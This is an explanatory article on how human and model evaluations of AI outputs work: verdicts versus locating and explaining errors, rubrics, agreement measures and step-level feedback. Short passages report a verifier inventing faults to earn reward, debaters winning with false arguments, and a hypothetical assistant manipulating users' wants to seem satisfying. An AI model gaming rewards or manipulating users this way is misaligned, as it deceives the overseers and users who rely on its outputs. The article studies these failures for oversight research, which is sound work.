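# How to judge human evaluations of AI outputs, and what counts as identifying and explaining an error

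## What an evaluation of an AI output consists of

An evaluation of an AI output is a checker's judgment of something an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a medical question, a mathematical proof or a computer program. A person who does the checking is called an evaluator, and a model that does it is called a model evaluator. The evaluation can be just "right" or "wrong", or it can also say where the output fails, what should be there instead and why the passage is an error. Developers use evaluations to rank and train AI systems, so a careless one can do damage well beyond the output it concerns.

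### Who evaluates, and what for

Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed AI systems in 26 domains and found that 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites this figure in a discussion of reviewers' limited attention. It also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To bring both to a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

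Evaluators differ widely in what they know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a group of five datasets of long solutions with the errors marked, drew on clinicians, licensed attorneys, programmers, scientists (most of them with doctorates) and veteran speakers of Lojban, a constructed language. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of university-level proofs, used reviewers with PhD-level training in mathematics. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave them questions chosen to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge.

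The simplest use of evaluations is to score models. Kong and colleagues tested models on 245 proof problems, and the best one, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5 out of 100 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones. A model verifier graded the proofs, but the researchers had trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations, so the scores depend indirectly on human evaluations.

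Developers also train models on evaluations directly. A reward model, whose scores steer the training of another model, is built from judged outputs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, trained a verifier to reproduce those scores, and then used the verifier's scores to reward a proof-writing model. Training critics, which are models that write out the flaws they find in an output, requires evaluations that contain more than a score. *FindTheFlaws* describes early work from 2022 in which Saunders and colleagues showed evaluators model-written critiques of summaries, and the evaluators found about 50 percent more flaws than they had unaided.

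Research on scalable oversight looks for procedures by which a weaker judge, either a person or a trusted model, can reliably evaluate the output of a stronger system. In debate, for instance, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of the judge. The evidence so far is mixed, and the experiments below used models from before 2025. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested two simple aids for people checking GPT-4's answers: arguments for both possible answers, and a research guide written by GPT-4. Neither gave an overall advantage. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports better results. Its participants solved exam problems less accurately than the models did, but when they criticised a model's answers, their final answers were more accurate than the model's. On mathematics problems from China's college entrance exam,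 they reached 53.12 percent, against 46.09 percent for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure the accuracy of final judgements, which a judge can get right without finding the actual flaw.

### Two kinds of rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a rule for turning them into marks. In the literature on AI evaluation, the word refers both to output rubrics, which are used to grade what the AI produced, and to evaluation rubrics, which are used to grade what the evaluator wrote about it. In a school, the first would be the sheet a teacher uses to mark an essay, and the second would be the sheet a head examiner uses to review the teacher's marking.

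The score for an output and the score for an evaluation of it are easy to confuse because they can share a scale. Under Shao and colleagues' output rubric, a proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it contains a fatal error or a critical gap. In a step they call meta-verification, they also score the verifier's evaluation 0, 0.5 or 1, based on whether the problems it reported really exist and whether they justify the score it gave. A good analysis of a proof that gets 0 can therefore get 1.

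They added the evaluation rubric because the verifier could earn full reward by giving the correct score while inventing the faults used to justify it. After the reward included a score for the analysis, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores did not change. The same model measured this rise and supplied the reward, which is a reason for some caution. Still, a rise in quality without a change in accuracy is what one would expect if the two rubrics measure different things.

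Most rubrics in current work grade outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) studies rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. Among other things, it tests whether the resulting grades agree with human judgements about which spreadsheets are right. *C2* (2026) uses rubrics in reward models that learn from people's choices between two responses, and it lists the ways such rubrics go wrong. Some leave out a key requirement of the prompt or add irrelevant ones. Others contradict themselves, demand more than the prompt asked for, or include vague questions such as "Is it accurate?" Nearly all of these faults are mismatches between the rubric and the task the AI was given, and none concerns what an evaluator should write down after finding a mistake.

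That question belongs to evaluation rubrics, and there are fewer of them to learn from. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) has eight "meta-rubrics" for grading reviews of scientific papers, not the papers themselves, derived from the reviewer guidelines of three machine-learning conferences. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) grade feedback on students' descriptions of short programs. The feedback should acknowledge what the student got right, identify at least one flaw if there is one, give guidance the student can act on, keep the answer suitably hidden and use a conversational tone. They applied the same criteria to 270 comments from nine teaching assistants and 90 from OpenAI's o1 model, so an evaluation rubric can serve for both people and models. But the criteria have to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Hiding the answer earns credit in this case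 because the student is supposed to try again, whereas an evaluator of AI outputs should usually state the answer.

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) applies one rubric to explanations by people and by six language models, and some of these explanations are outputs while others are evaluations. To count as an explanation under the rubric, a text must state an action and a reason; evidence raises it to a higher type. If a model is explaining its own answer to a reading-comprehension question, the explanation is part of the output. In the paper's essay-scoring task, though, the explanation defends a judgement about somebody else's text, so the same criteria are used to grade an evaluation.

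### The four parts, on one program

A short program makes the parts of an evaluation visible. The exercise is Aizu Online Judge's *List of Top 3 Hills*, from a site of programming problems. The input is the heights of ten mountains, and the program should print the three greatest in descending order. *FindTheFlaws* contains an attempt whose core comes to this, with the variables renamed:

```python
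# hills: the list of ten numbers from the input
hills.sort(reverse=True)
for place in range(3):
    if place > 0 and hills[place] == hills[place - 1]:
        continue
    print(hills[place])
```

The program reads the ten heights, sorts them from greatest to least and goes through the first three. The `if` line compares each height with the one before it, and if the two are equal, `continue` skips to the next without printing. When the three greatest heights are 900, 900 and 800, the program prints only 900 and 800, when it should print three lines. The error was deliberately added. Recchia and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to introduce a subtle bug in order to obtain flawed programs for this dataset.

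A hurried evaluator can also miss this error. Someone who ran only the first of the exercise's two sample inputs would pass the program, because the three greatest heights in that sample are all different and the program prints the correct output. Only the second sample, which has two mountains of 900 metres, exposes the error.

Here are four evaluations that someone might write of it, made up for illustration.

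| Evaluation | Parts it contains |
| --- | --- |
| "Wrong." | Verdict |
| "Wrong. The fault is in the line that compares each height with the one before." | Verdict, location |
| "Wrong. The fault is in the line that compares each height with the one before. Delete it and the `continue` under it." | Verdict, location, correction |
| "Wrong. The line that compares each height with the one before makes the program skip a repeated height. For 900, 900 and 800 it prints only 900 and 800, and the task requires three lines. Delete the comparison and the `continue` under it." | Verdict, location, correction, explanation |

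The verdict is only the judgement that the output is correct or flawed. The location is the step, sentence or stretch of text where the evaluator places the error. The correction is what the evaluator thinks should have been there instead, which in this program is nothing. The explanation covers why the passage is wrong and what results from the error. The last evaluation in the table explains the error with an input that makes the program fail, so readers can check it by running the program.

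An evaluator can get a later part of the table right and an earlier one wrong, so a part doesn't always presuppose the one before it. *FindTheFlaws* includes an argument by GPT-4 that gives the right location but the wrong verdict for the hills program. GPT-4 picked out the comparison with the previous height and called it unnecessary, but concluded that the program is correct. One of the human annotators objected that the check does affect correctness, and added that besides missing a line, an output of 900 and 800 doesn't show whether two mountains were 900 metres high or two were 800.

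A correction can be wrong even when the verdict and location are right. Suppose an evaluator sees that the program prints too few lines, correctly locates the error in the comparison, and proposes removing duplicate heights before sorting so that the program prints three different values. On the second sample, the repaired program would print 900, 800 and 700, but the exercise expects 900, 900 and 800.

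Explanations of an error vary in how specific they are. GPT-4 also argued against the program, locating the bug in the comparison and warning that the code "might not print the correct top 3 heights" when there are duplicates. An annotator called this "somewhat correct" but wanted GPT-4 to be more specific about what goes wrong: the program skips a height equal to the previous one.

Not everyone who collects evaluations asks for all four parts. Kong and colleagues' experts supplied all four: a judgement of whether the proof is valid, the numbers of the faulty steps, an analysis and suggested corrections. The first training set that Shao and colleagues assembled gave only a score for each proof. Education research made a similar distinction long before there were capable language models. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a review of formative feedback by Shute concluded that effective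 feedback should both verify whether an answer is correct and elaborate on the correct answer or on why the given one is wrong. Verification corresponds to the verdict, and elaboration covers most of the other three parts.

### Agreement between evaluators

Evaluators of the same output often disagree, and any use of their work needs a measure of how much. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same judgement. Its weakness is that people who judge at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

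kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators judge 100 programs and each calls half of them right. If their judgements were independent, both would say "right" in a quarter of the cases and both would say "wrong" in a quarter, so chance agreement is 50 percent. If they agree on 80 programs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

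The same 80 percent agreement can be worthless to someone who wants to find errors. Suppose each evaluator calls 90 of the 100 programs correct. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. With these totals, 80 percent agreement is possible only if both evaluators call the same 80 programs correct and never call the same program flawed.

*FindTheFlaws* reports agreement figures that fit the formula. Programmers judging whether code was correct agreed in 96.6 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.932. Two medical reviewers marking individual sentences about surgery agreed on 79.9 percent, with a kappa of 0.577, close to the worked example. Clinicians answering hard exam questions agreed only 60.8 percent of the time, but their kappa was not much lower, at 0.510, because each question had five possible answers and chance agreement was only about 20 percent.

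Kappa works equally well when the thing being judged is an evaluation. Chen and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Koutcheme and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts judge feedback on student programs. Kappa was 0.48 on whether the feedback identified every issue, 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing issues, and only 0.22 on whether it identified at least one issue.

Kappa doesn't measure whether the evaluators are right, or whether they agree about anything beyond the judgements it was computed from. Two people may both write "wrong" under the hills program, one because it skips a repeated height and the other because he mistakenly believes it sorts from least to greatest. If kappa is computed on their verdicts, this counts as agreement.

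## What a bare verdict of right or wrong leaves out

A verdict has only two possible values, so two evaluators who reject the hills program for different reasons count as agreeing. Having only two values also limits how much a verdict can show about the evaluator and how much a model can learn from it in training.

### How far guessing gets an evaluator

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information on average. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A verdict carries less on average when one answer is more likely. If three quarters of the outputs are correct, a perfect evaluator's verdicts carry an average of 0.81 bits each. Identifying the first wrong step in a solution provides more information. Suppose that half of a set of ten-step solutions are correct, and that the first errors in the other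 half are spread evenly across the ten steps. A perfect report of whether a solution has an error, and at which step the first one occurs, then carries about 2.7 bits on average.

With only two possible answers, guessing works well. An evaluator who tosses a coin for each solution gets half of the verdicts right. Consider a better evaluator, who is checking ten-step solutions that all contain an error, though she doesn't know that. She finds the real error in 40 percent of them. In the other 60 percent she finds nothing and guesses:

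right verdicts = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70

Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, but she found the error in only 0.40 / 0.70 = 57 percent of those cases. The other right verdicts are lucky guesses, and someone who sees only her verdicts can't tell which ones they are.

Now suppose she also has to name the faulty step whenever she calls a solution flawed. If she has found nothing and guesses "flawed", she must pick one of ten steps at random, so luck rarely helps her:

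right verdict and right step = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.43

She found the error in 0.40 / 0.43 = 93 percent of these successes. Her ability hasn't changed, but her score has dropped from 70 to 43 percent, which is much closer to the share of errors she actually finds. In practice luck would help a little more, because an evaluator can guess the step that looks hardest, where errors are probably more common.

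Naming the step also makes it easier to tell a competent evaluator from someone who isn't trying. Someone who judges ten flawed solutions by tossing a coin and picks steps at random has a 17 percent chance of getting seven or more verdicts right, enough to match the evaluator in the example. Their chance of naming four or more of the faulty steps is about one in a thousand.

The gap is just as wide when some of the solutions are correct. Suppose half of them are, and the evaluator guesses on these too because she finds no error in them. Each of her verdicts carries about 0.03 bits of information on whether the solution is flawed. If she also names steps, each report carries about 0.43 bits on whether there is an error and where it is, roughly fourteen times as much.

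An evaluator can also score well by marking every output correct. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, this evaluator scores 75 percent and never finds an error. The score rises with the model's accuracy, and an evaluator who habitually defers to the model comes close to following this strategy.

### Flagging a solution and naming its error

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to measure whether evaluators find the actual error. They point out that scalable oversight researchers had mostly measured whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision, and paid much less attention to whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution knows what is wrong with it. A judge who rejects a solution because of some other cue might fail on harder problems.

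For example, suppose that debate judges become less accurate as the questions get harder. The judges may find the debates harder to follow, or the debaters may have started winning with false arguments. The second possibility is much more worrying, because training would then reward dishonest debaters. Since the judges' accuracy falls in both cases, researchers need to know what the real flaws are and check whether the debaters point to them.

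The errors in the five datasets come from different places:

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics, science and finance, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, which experts usually revised to make the error subtler |
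| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's own mistakes, on questions selected so that it failed 80 percent of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, each with a program and arguments for and against it | GPT-4 put a bug into about half of the programs |
| CELS | 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban | Mistakes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made while arguing for opposite answers |

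In the basic test, a model receives a question and a proposed solution, judges whether the solution is correct or flawed, and describes any errors it finds. The researchers compare its verdict with the known truth. If the solution is flawed, another model compares the first model's description of the error with the reference annotation, the expert account of what is wrong. On GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, the model being tested has to identify the first error.

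These are the results on GPQA Diamond Plus:

| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawed solutions with the reference error named | Correct solutions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Newer models have superseded all five, but the table shows the gap between flagging a solution as wrong and naming its error. GPT-4o named the reference error in at most 55 percent of the flawed solutions it rejected. The two measures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on flagging, but it named the reference error in just over half of the flawed solutions, and it also flagged most of the correct ones.

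Part of the gap comes from models that flag too readily. GPT-4o flagged 34.1 percent of the correct solutions, so it presumably flagged some of the flawed ones without detecting a problem. If it flagged the same share of the flawed solutions in which it detected no problem, then it detected a problem in about 62 percent of the flawed solutions. That would explain 13 of the 34 points between flagging a solution and naming its error. Another part may come from the flawed solutions' wrong final answers. A model that works out the question itself and gets a different answer can reject the solution without finding the faulty step.

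Strict matching lowers the naming figures too. The model that compared descriptions with the reference was told to accept only those that explicitly mentioned the same errors, so a model that described the right problem loosely, or placed it one step later, might get no credit. In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues report that even when they showed o3 the correct and flawed solutions with their labels, its account of the first error matched the reference only 78.5 percent of the time. A naming score of 65 percent is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

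The 2026 version also tests stronger models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best naming score on GPQA Diamond Plus rose only to 69.1 percent. Scores were higher on Modified TheoremQA (87.4 percent) and Adversarial MedQA (80.4 percent).

Adversarial MedQA also contains a real case of the constant-answer problem. The researchers evaluated models on the 222 questions they considered reliable, and GPT-4's answer was flawed in 160 of them. Anyone who wrote "flawed" every time would have scored 72.1 percent. The clinicians used as the human baseline scored 57.7 percent and GPT-4o scored 62.0 percent, so verdicts alone make both look worse than someone who never read the questions. On naming the error, the clinicians scored 34.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 30.2 percent, while the constant answer would have scored zero.

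A right verdict can come with bad reasoning. In Python650, GPT-4 wrote an argument for the right verdict on each of the 648 programs, in some cases because the prompt had told it which side to take, and human annotators found problems in 323 of these arguments. Such problems are hard to catch. When Recchia and colleagues used only arguments with a right conclusion and faulty reasoning, o3-mini identified the reference flaw in 23.6 percent of them, and the human baseline was 26.4 percent. These low rates partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw, but the researchers also saw both models and annotators miss subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

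An evaluator can reject the right sentence and still not know what is wrong with it. Judging smaller pieces of text should narrow the gap between flagging errors and explaining them, because a verdict on one sentence already gives the error's location. The gap did narrow on the surgery arguments in CELS, where GPT-4o flagged 76.7 percent of the flawed sentences and correctly explained the error in 74.7 percent, while o3-mini flagged 84.7 percent and explained 81.9 percent. On Lojban, however, GPT-4o flagged 75.0 percent of the flawed sentences and explained only 52.5 percent, and o3-mini flagged 90.3 percent and explained 71.5 percent.

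### What a model can learn from a verdict

Suppose a developer is training the model that wrote the hills program, and the only feedback is "wrong". The fault could be in the line that sorts the heights, in the loop or in the comparison, and the verdict doesn't show which. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each gets a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on a verdict, training penalizes every step of a failed solution, including the correct ones. Working out which steps caused the failure is called the credit-assignment problem.

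This problem is worst on hard tasks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) points out that most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so one more verdict of "wrong" adds little information. If 90 percent of attempts fail, that verdict carries only 0.15 bits. Identifying the step with the first error in a ten-step solution could add as much as 3.3 bits.

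Several experiments have compared feedback on whole outputs with feedback on their parts. The models are now old, but the comparisons are still useful. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples and then learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that ended in the right number, then repeated the cycle.

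| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step in a solution with the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating complete solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The two versions got the right answer about equally often, but the one trained on final answers more often got there by faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty steps are noisy. When both raters had to object to a step, the figures were 4.8 percent for the version trained by imitation and 7.9 percent for the one trained on final answers. When one rater's objection was enough, they were 18.0 and 31.7 percent.

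In one of the faulty solutions, the problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. Training on final answers rewards the sentence about two days in a day as much as the rest of the solution.

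Another of Uesato and colleagues' comparisons is more relevant here because it involves learning from evaluations of solutions, not imitating solutions. They trained two reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions. One learned from whether each solution's final answer was right. The other also learned from people's marks of the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The difference was small. With the first model, 14.8 percent of the chosen answers were wrong, and 4.4 percent of the right ones had a faulty step. With the second, the figures were 14.1 and 3.5 percent.

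The reward model trained on final-answer labels also learned something about the steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, a model trained on verdicts of right or wrong might have much less opportunity to learn which steps are good.

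Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (from a collection called MATH) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human judgements of single steps from 75,000 solutions. They tested each reward model by having it choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on whole-solution verdicts and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

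These large reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Human labels were too expensive, so they used their large step-trained reward model as the labeller. Smaller reward models learned from its step labels, from its verdicts on whole solutions, or from an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The labeller's verdicts also did better than the automatic check, which approves any solution that reaches the right answer, even if the reasoning is bad. So a verdict is more useful when the labeller has read the solution, and step labels help further. Human labellers would make different mistakes from a model, though, and this experiment doesn't show how much that would matter.

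Uesato and colleagues found only a small difference. Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with these results to the amount of data. In their experiment, a small number of step labels was about as useful as a large number of whole-solution verdicts, and step labels had a clear advantage when there were equally many of both. The choice of solutions also mattered, since each label was about 2.6 times as useful when most of the labelled solutions were wrong but convincing as when the solutions were chosen at random.

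They also argue that marking the first error takes little more work than giving a verdict, and the argument applies to any human evaluator. In most of their data collection, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step. For a correct solution, step labels then contain the same information as a verdict, and for a flawed one they add only the location of the first error. Without an answer key, a person usually has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so writing down the step number takes only a few more seconds. Sometimes a test reveals an error without locating it. Someone who runs the hills program on 900, 900 and 800 learns that it is faulty but not which line is wrong. Proofs and medical arguments often can't be tested this way.

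### Marked passages in ordinary text

Ordinary text does not divide neatly into steps the way mathematical solutions do. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested feedback on parts of a text in two settings.

The simpler experiment trained GPT-2 to produce less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity detector supplying the reward. In one version the detector scored only the finished text. In the other it ran after every sentence, and the reward was the change in toxicity that sentence caused. The measure of success was the worst toxicity score among four outputs per prompt, averaged across prompts. It was 0.192 for GPT-2 without this training, 0.130 with one score per text, and 0.081 with a score per sentence. Both versions used the same detector, so its accuracy can't explain the difference between them, but scoring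 every sentence let training connect each score to a particular sentence.

In the other setting, human workers read answers of several sentences and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; false or unsupported facts; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind. For comparison, the same workers also said which of two answers was better overall. Like a verdict of right or wrong, such a preference leaves out the reason.

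When workers later compared answers from the two trained models, they rated the one trained on marked errors better in 30.5 percent of cases, worse in 24.5 percent, and equal in 45 percent. This advantage is modest and comes from small models, but it appeared even though the test measured overall preference, which the other model had been trained for.

Training on preferences greatly reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance, repetition and incoherence more common than before. A single overall judgement can reward a model for getting better in one way while it gets worse in another. Overall preferences were also hard to predict. The reward model trained on them predicted the workers' choices only 57.2 percent of the time, while the reward model for missing information got 70.9 percent of its comparisons right.

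Separate judgements also let a developer decide how to balance qualities that conflict. When Wu and colleagues gave more weight to relevance, the answers became shorter but less complete and less factual. A model trained on overall preferences also balances these qualities, but the developer can't see or adjust the balance.

Marking errors and giving preferences both took a worker about six minutes per question, and the pay was the same. The comparison favours marking somewhat, because the workers who gave preferences had to read four answers and compare all six pairs, while those who marked errors read only one answer. Even so, it shows that reading can take up so much of an evaluator's time that a shorter form of feedback saves little.

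### Written feedback and edits

A marked passage still doesn't show a model what to write instead. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a large collection of written human feedback made at Nvidia. They observe that when a response of several thousand words gets a low mark for factual correctness, the mark may not be enough to work out where the mistakes are. They cite 2022 work by Welleck and colleagues in which feedback in words helped models more than a rating did, on tasks that included mathematics and reducing toxicity. That feedback came from comparing the output with a known right answer, so it was unclear whether feedback would help as much on open-ended tasks, which have no such answer.

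More than 7,000 annotators took part in the Nvidia project. Each wrote between 50 and 250 words about a response, starting with a standard sentence that rated it on a five-point scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". A separate group then used the feedback to edit the responses. The resulting training data contain feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. Feedback on code was the longest, averaging about 519 characters. The researchers think this is because annotators who check code find concrete faults to report.

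They used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits a response to follow it. A third model writes the first draft. In March 2025 the system's best configuration scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. It produced many drafts, feedback texts and edits for each request, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The score alone doesn't show how much the written feedback contributed.

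The project also ran into problems that don't arise with verdicts. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback made them 32 characters longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. A model trained on the good edits often returned the response unchanged. Human editors leave most of a text as it is, so copying all of it is an easy way for a model to imitate them. To correct both faults, the researchers assembled 3,274 examples that paired a good edit with a bad or missing one, and trained a model to tell them apart.

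Although Wang and colleagues designed their project to go beyond ratings, they still needed the rating at the start of each piece of feedback to decide which feedback to trust. Three to five annotators assessed each response, and when one gave a very different rating from the others, the researchers usually found on inspection that this person was mistaken. They kept only the three pieces of feedback for each response whose ratings agreed best. A program can compare ratings automatically, but comparing paragraphs would have been much harder.

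### When a verdict is enough

Verdicts are easy to combine for the same reason. Suppose three evaluators each judge flawed solutions correctly 70 percent of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right 78 percent of the time, though voting helps less when evaluators tend to miss the same errors. There is no equally simple way to combine three explanations.

Verdicts can also take very little human work. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, training a model on final answers required only a number for each problem, while training one by imitation required a whole written solution. A program checked the answers. One round of training included 96 attempts at each of 7,118 problems, so it required 683,328 verdicts, far more than people could have supplied.

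Training on those verdicts cut the model's error rate on the test problems from 41.5 percent to 23.5 percent, counting its most common answer to each problem. No single verdict identifies a good step, but good steps appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so training on hundreds of thousands of attempts favours them. The same process discourages most of the bad steps that happened to precede a right answer, though some remain, like the two days in a day.

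Developers have since used this approach in much stronger models. Wang and colleagues list reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers among the methods behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. On Arena Hard, R1 came within 0.4 points of their own system, which used 7,000 annotators. Much of that test consists of mathematics, coding and logic problems, whose answers are the easiest to check. Wang and colleagues argue that the method can't be applied to tasks such as writing a speech or proposing a research idea, because there is no right answer to check against.

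Uesato and colleagues give a good general rule that feedback on results is appropriate when the results can be measured reliably and completely. One of their examples is computer chip layout. Engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, and a layout that does well on such measures is a good one, however strange it looks. Judging every design decision would take much expertise and might add little. With factual questions, however, a reader who can't see the sources has no good reason to rely on an answer, even if it is right. In teaching, the steps are often what the student wants to learn.

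The rule also excludes cases where bad behaviour improves the result. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise user satisfaction. It might learn to steer people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, and the users would keep reporting that they were satisfied. More verdicts of the same kind would strengthen the habit. Mathematics rarely has this problem because bad reasoning tends to produce wrong answers. The success of verdicts there is therefore weak evidence about fields where a bad process can still lead to a good verdict.

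Even in mathematics, a verdict of right or wrong is less adequate for proofs, which have no final number to compare. When Shao and colleagues rewarded their verifier only for giving the right score, it could earn the reward while reporting faults that did not exist.

Developers mostly turn to human evaluators when no program can do the checking. The evaluator then has to read the whole output whatever form the feedback takes, so a bare verdict saves much less work than it does when a program compares two numbers. A bare verdict can still be enough for estimating how often a system fails, when nobody needs to repair a particular output, but the evaluators have to be accurate. The evaluator in the worked example calls 70 percent of flawed solutions flawed, and 50 percent of correct ones. If she rejects 60 percent of a large batch, the estimated failure rate is 50 percent. If she rejects 62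 percent, just two points more, the estimate rises by ten points to 60 percent.

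## Locating the error

Evaluators can locate an error in the whole answer, a sentence, a numbered step, or any stretch of text they choose to mark. Smaller units are more useful for repairing the output, but choosing them takes more judgement, and evaluators agree on them less often.

### What an evaluator can point to

| Unit | What the evaluator decides | What usually counts as a hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
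| Whole answer | Whether there is an error anywhere | The same verdict as the reference |
| Sentence | Whether each sentence is flawed | The same label on the same sentence |
| Numbered step | Which step contains the first error | The same step number |
| Marked stretch of text | Where each error begins and ends | Enough overlap with a stretch in the reference |

An evaluator who marks the whole answer as the error adds nothing to the verdict, but sometimes can't be more specific. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations. After a pilot run, the researchers added a tag for entire passages too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors reliably.

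Sentences are a convenient unit because most texts are already divided into them. But the evaluator has to judge every sentence, including the correct ones, and the surgery arguments in CELS alone contain 2,383. A program can also divide the text incorrectly, as happened in the Lojban arguments, where some sentences were split at periods that didn't end them. Recchia and colleagues had to merge the pieces and renumber the reviewers' comments. And if a sentence makes three claims, labeling it "flawed" doesn't show which of them is false.

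Steps need more preparation because models divide their solutions unevenly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 mathematical solutions to test whether models can find the earliest wrong step. Some solutions came in many tiny fragments and others in a few long paragraphs. The researchers had a language model put in new breaks and threw out any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

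The size of the steps affects how hard it is to locate the error. *ProcessBench* has flawed solutions that average 5.3 steps for grade-school problems and 8.9 for the olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. Someone who picks a step at random would be right roughly one time in five on the first set and one time in nine on the second. Hit rates from datasets with different step sizes aren't directly comparable.

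### The first error in a chain of steps

A mistake in one step usually spoils the steps after it. Consider this problem, made up for illustration. A baker makes six trays of 25 rolls, keeps 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of ten. She sells the bags for $3 each and pays $6 for her market stall. How much money does she have left? The correct answer is $30, but a model gets $27:

| Step | Calculation | Is the calculation right? | Label if only the first error counts | Label if all later steps count as wrong |
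| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 × 25 = 150 rolls | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 150 − 30 = 110 rolls | No | First error | Wrong |
| 3 | 110 / 10 = 11 bags | Yes | No label | Wrong |
| 4 | 11 × $3 = $33 | Yes | No label | Wrong |
| 5 | $33 − $6 = $27 | Yes | No label | Wrong |

The only slip is in step 2, which should give 120. Step 3's answer of 11 bags is false, because the baker fills 12, but it follows correctly from the 110 rolls in step 2. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about whether step 3 is an error, even though both had found and understood the slip. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for asking only for the earliest error.

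Counting the later steps as errors would also make the number of errors depend on where the slip occurred. The slip in step 2 would count as four errors, while the same slip in step 5 would count as one. An evaluator who named only step 2 would seem to have found a quarter of the errors, even though she had found the only one.

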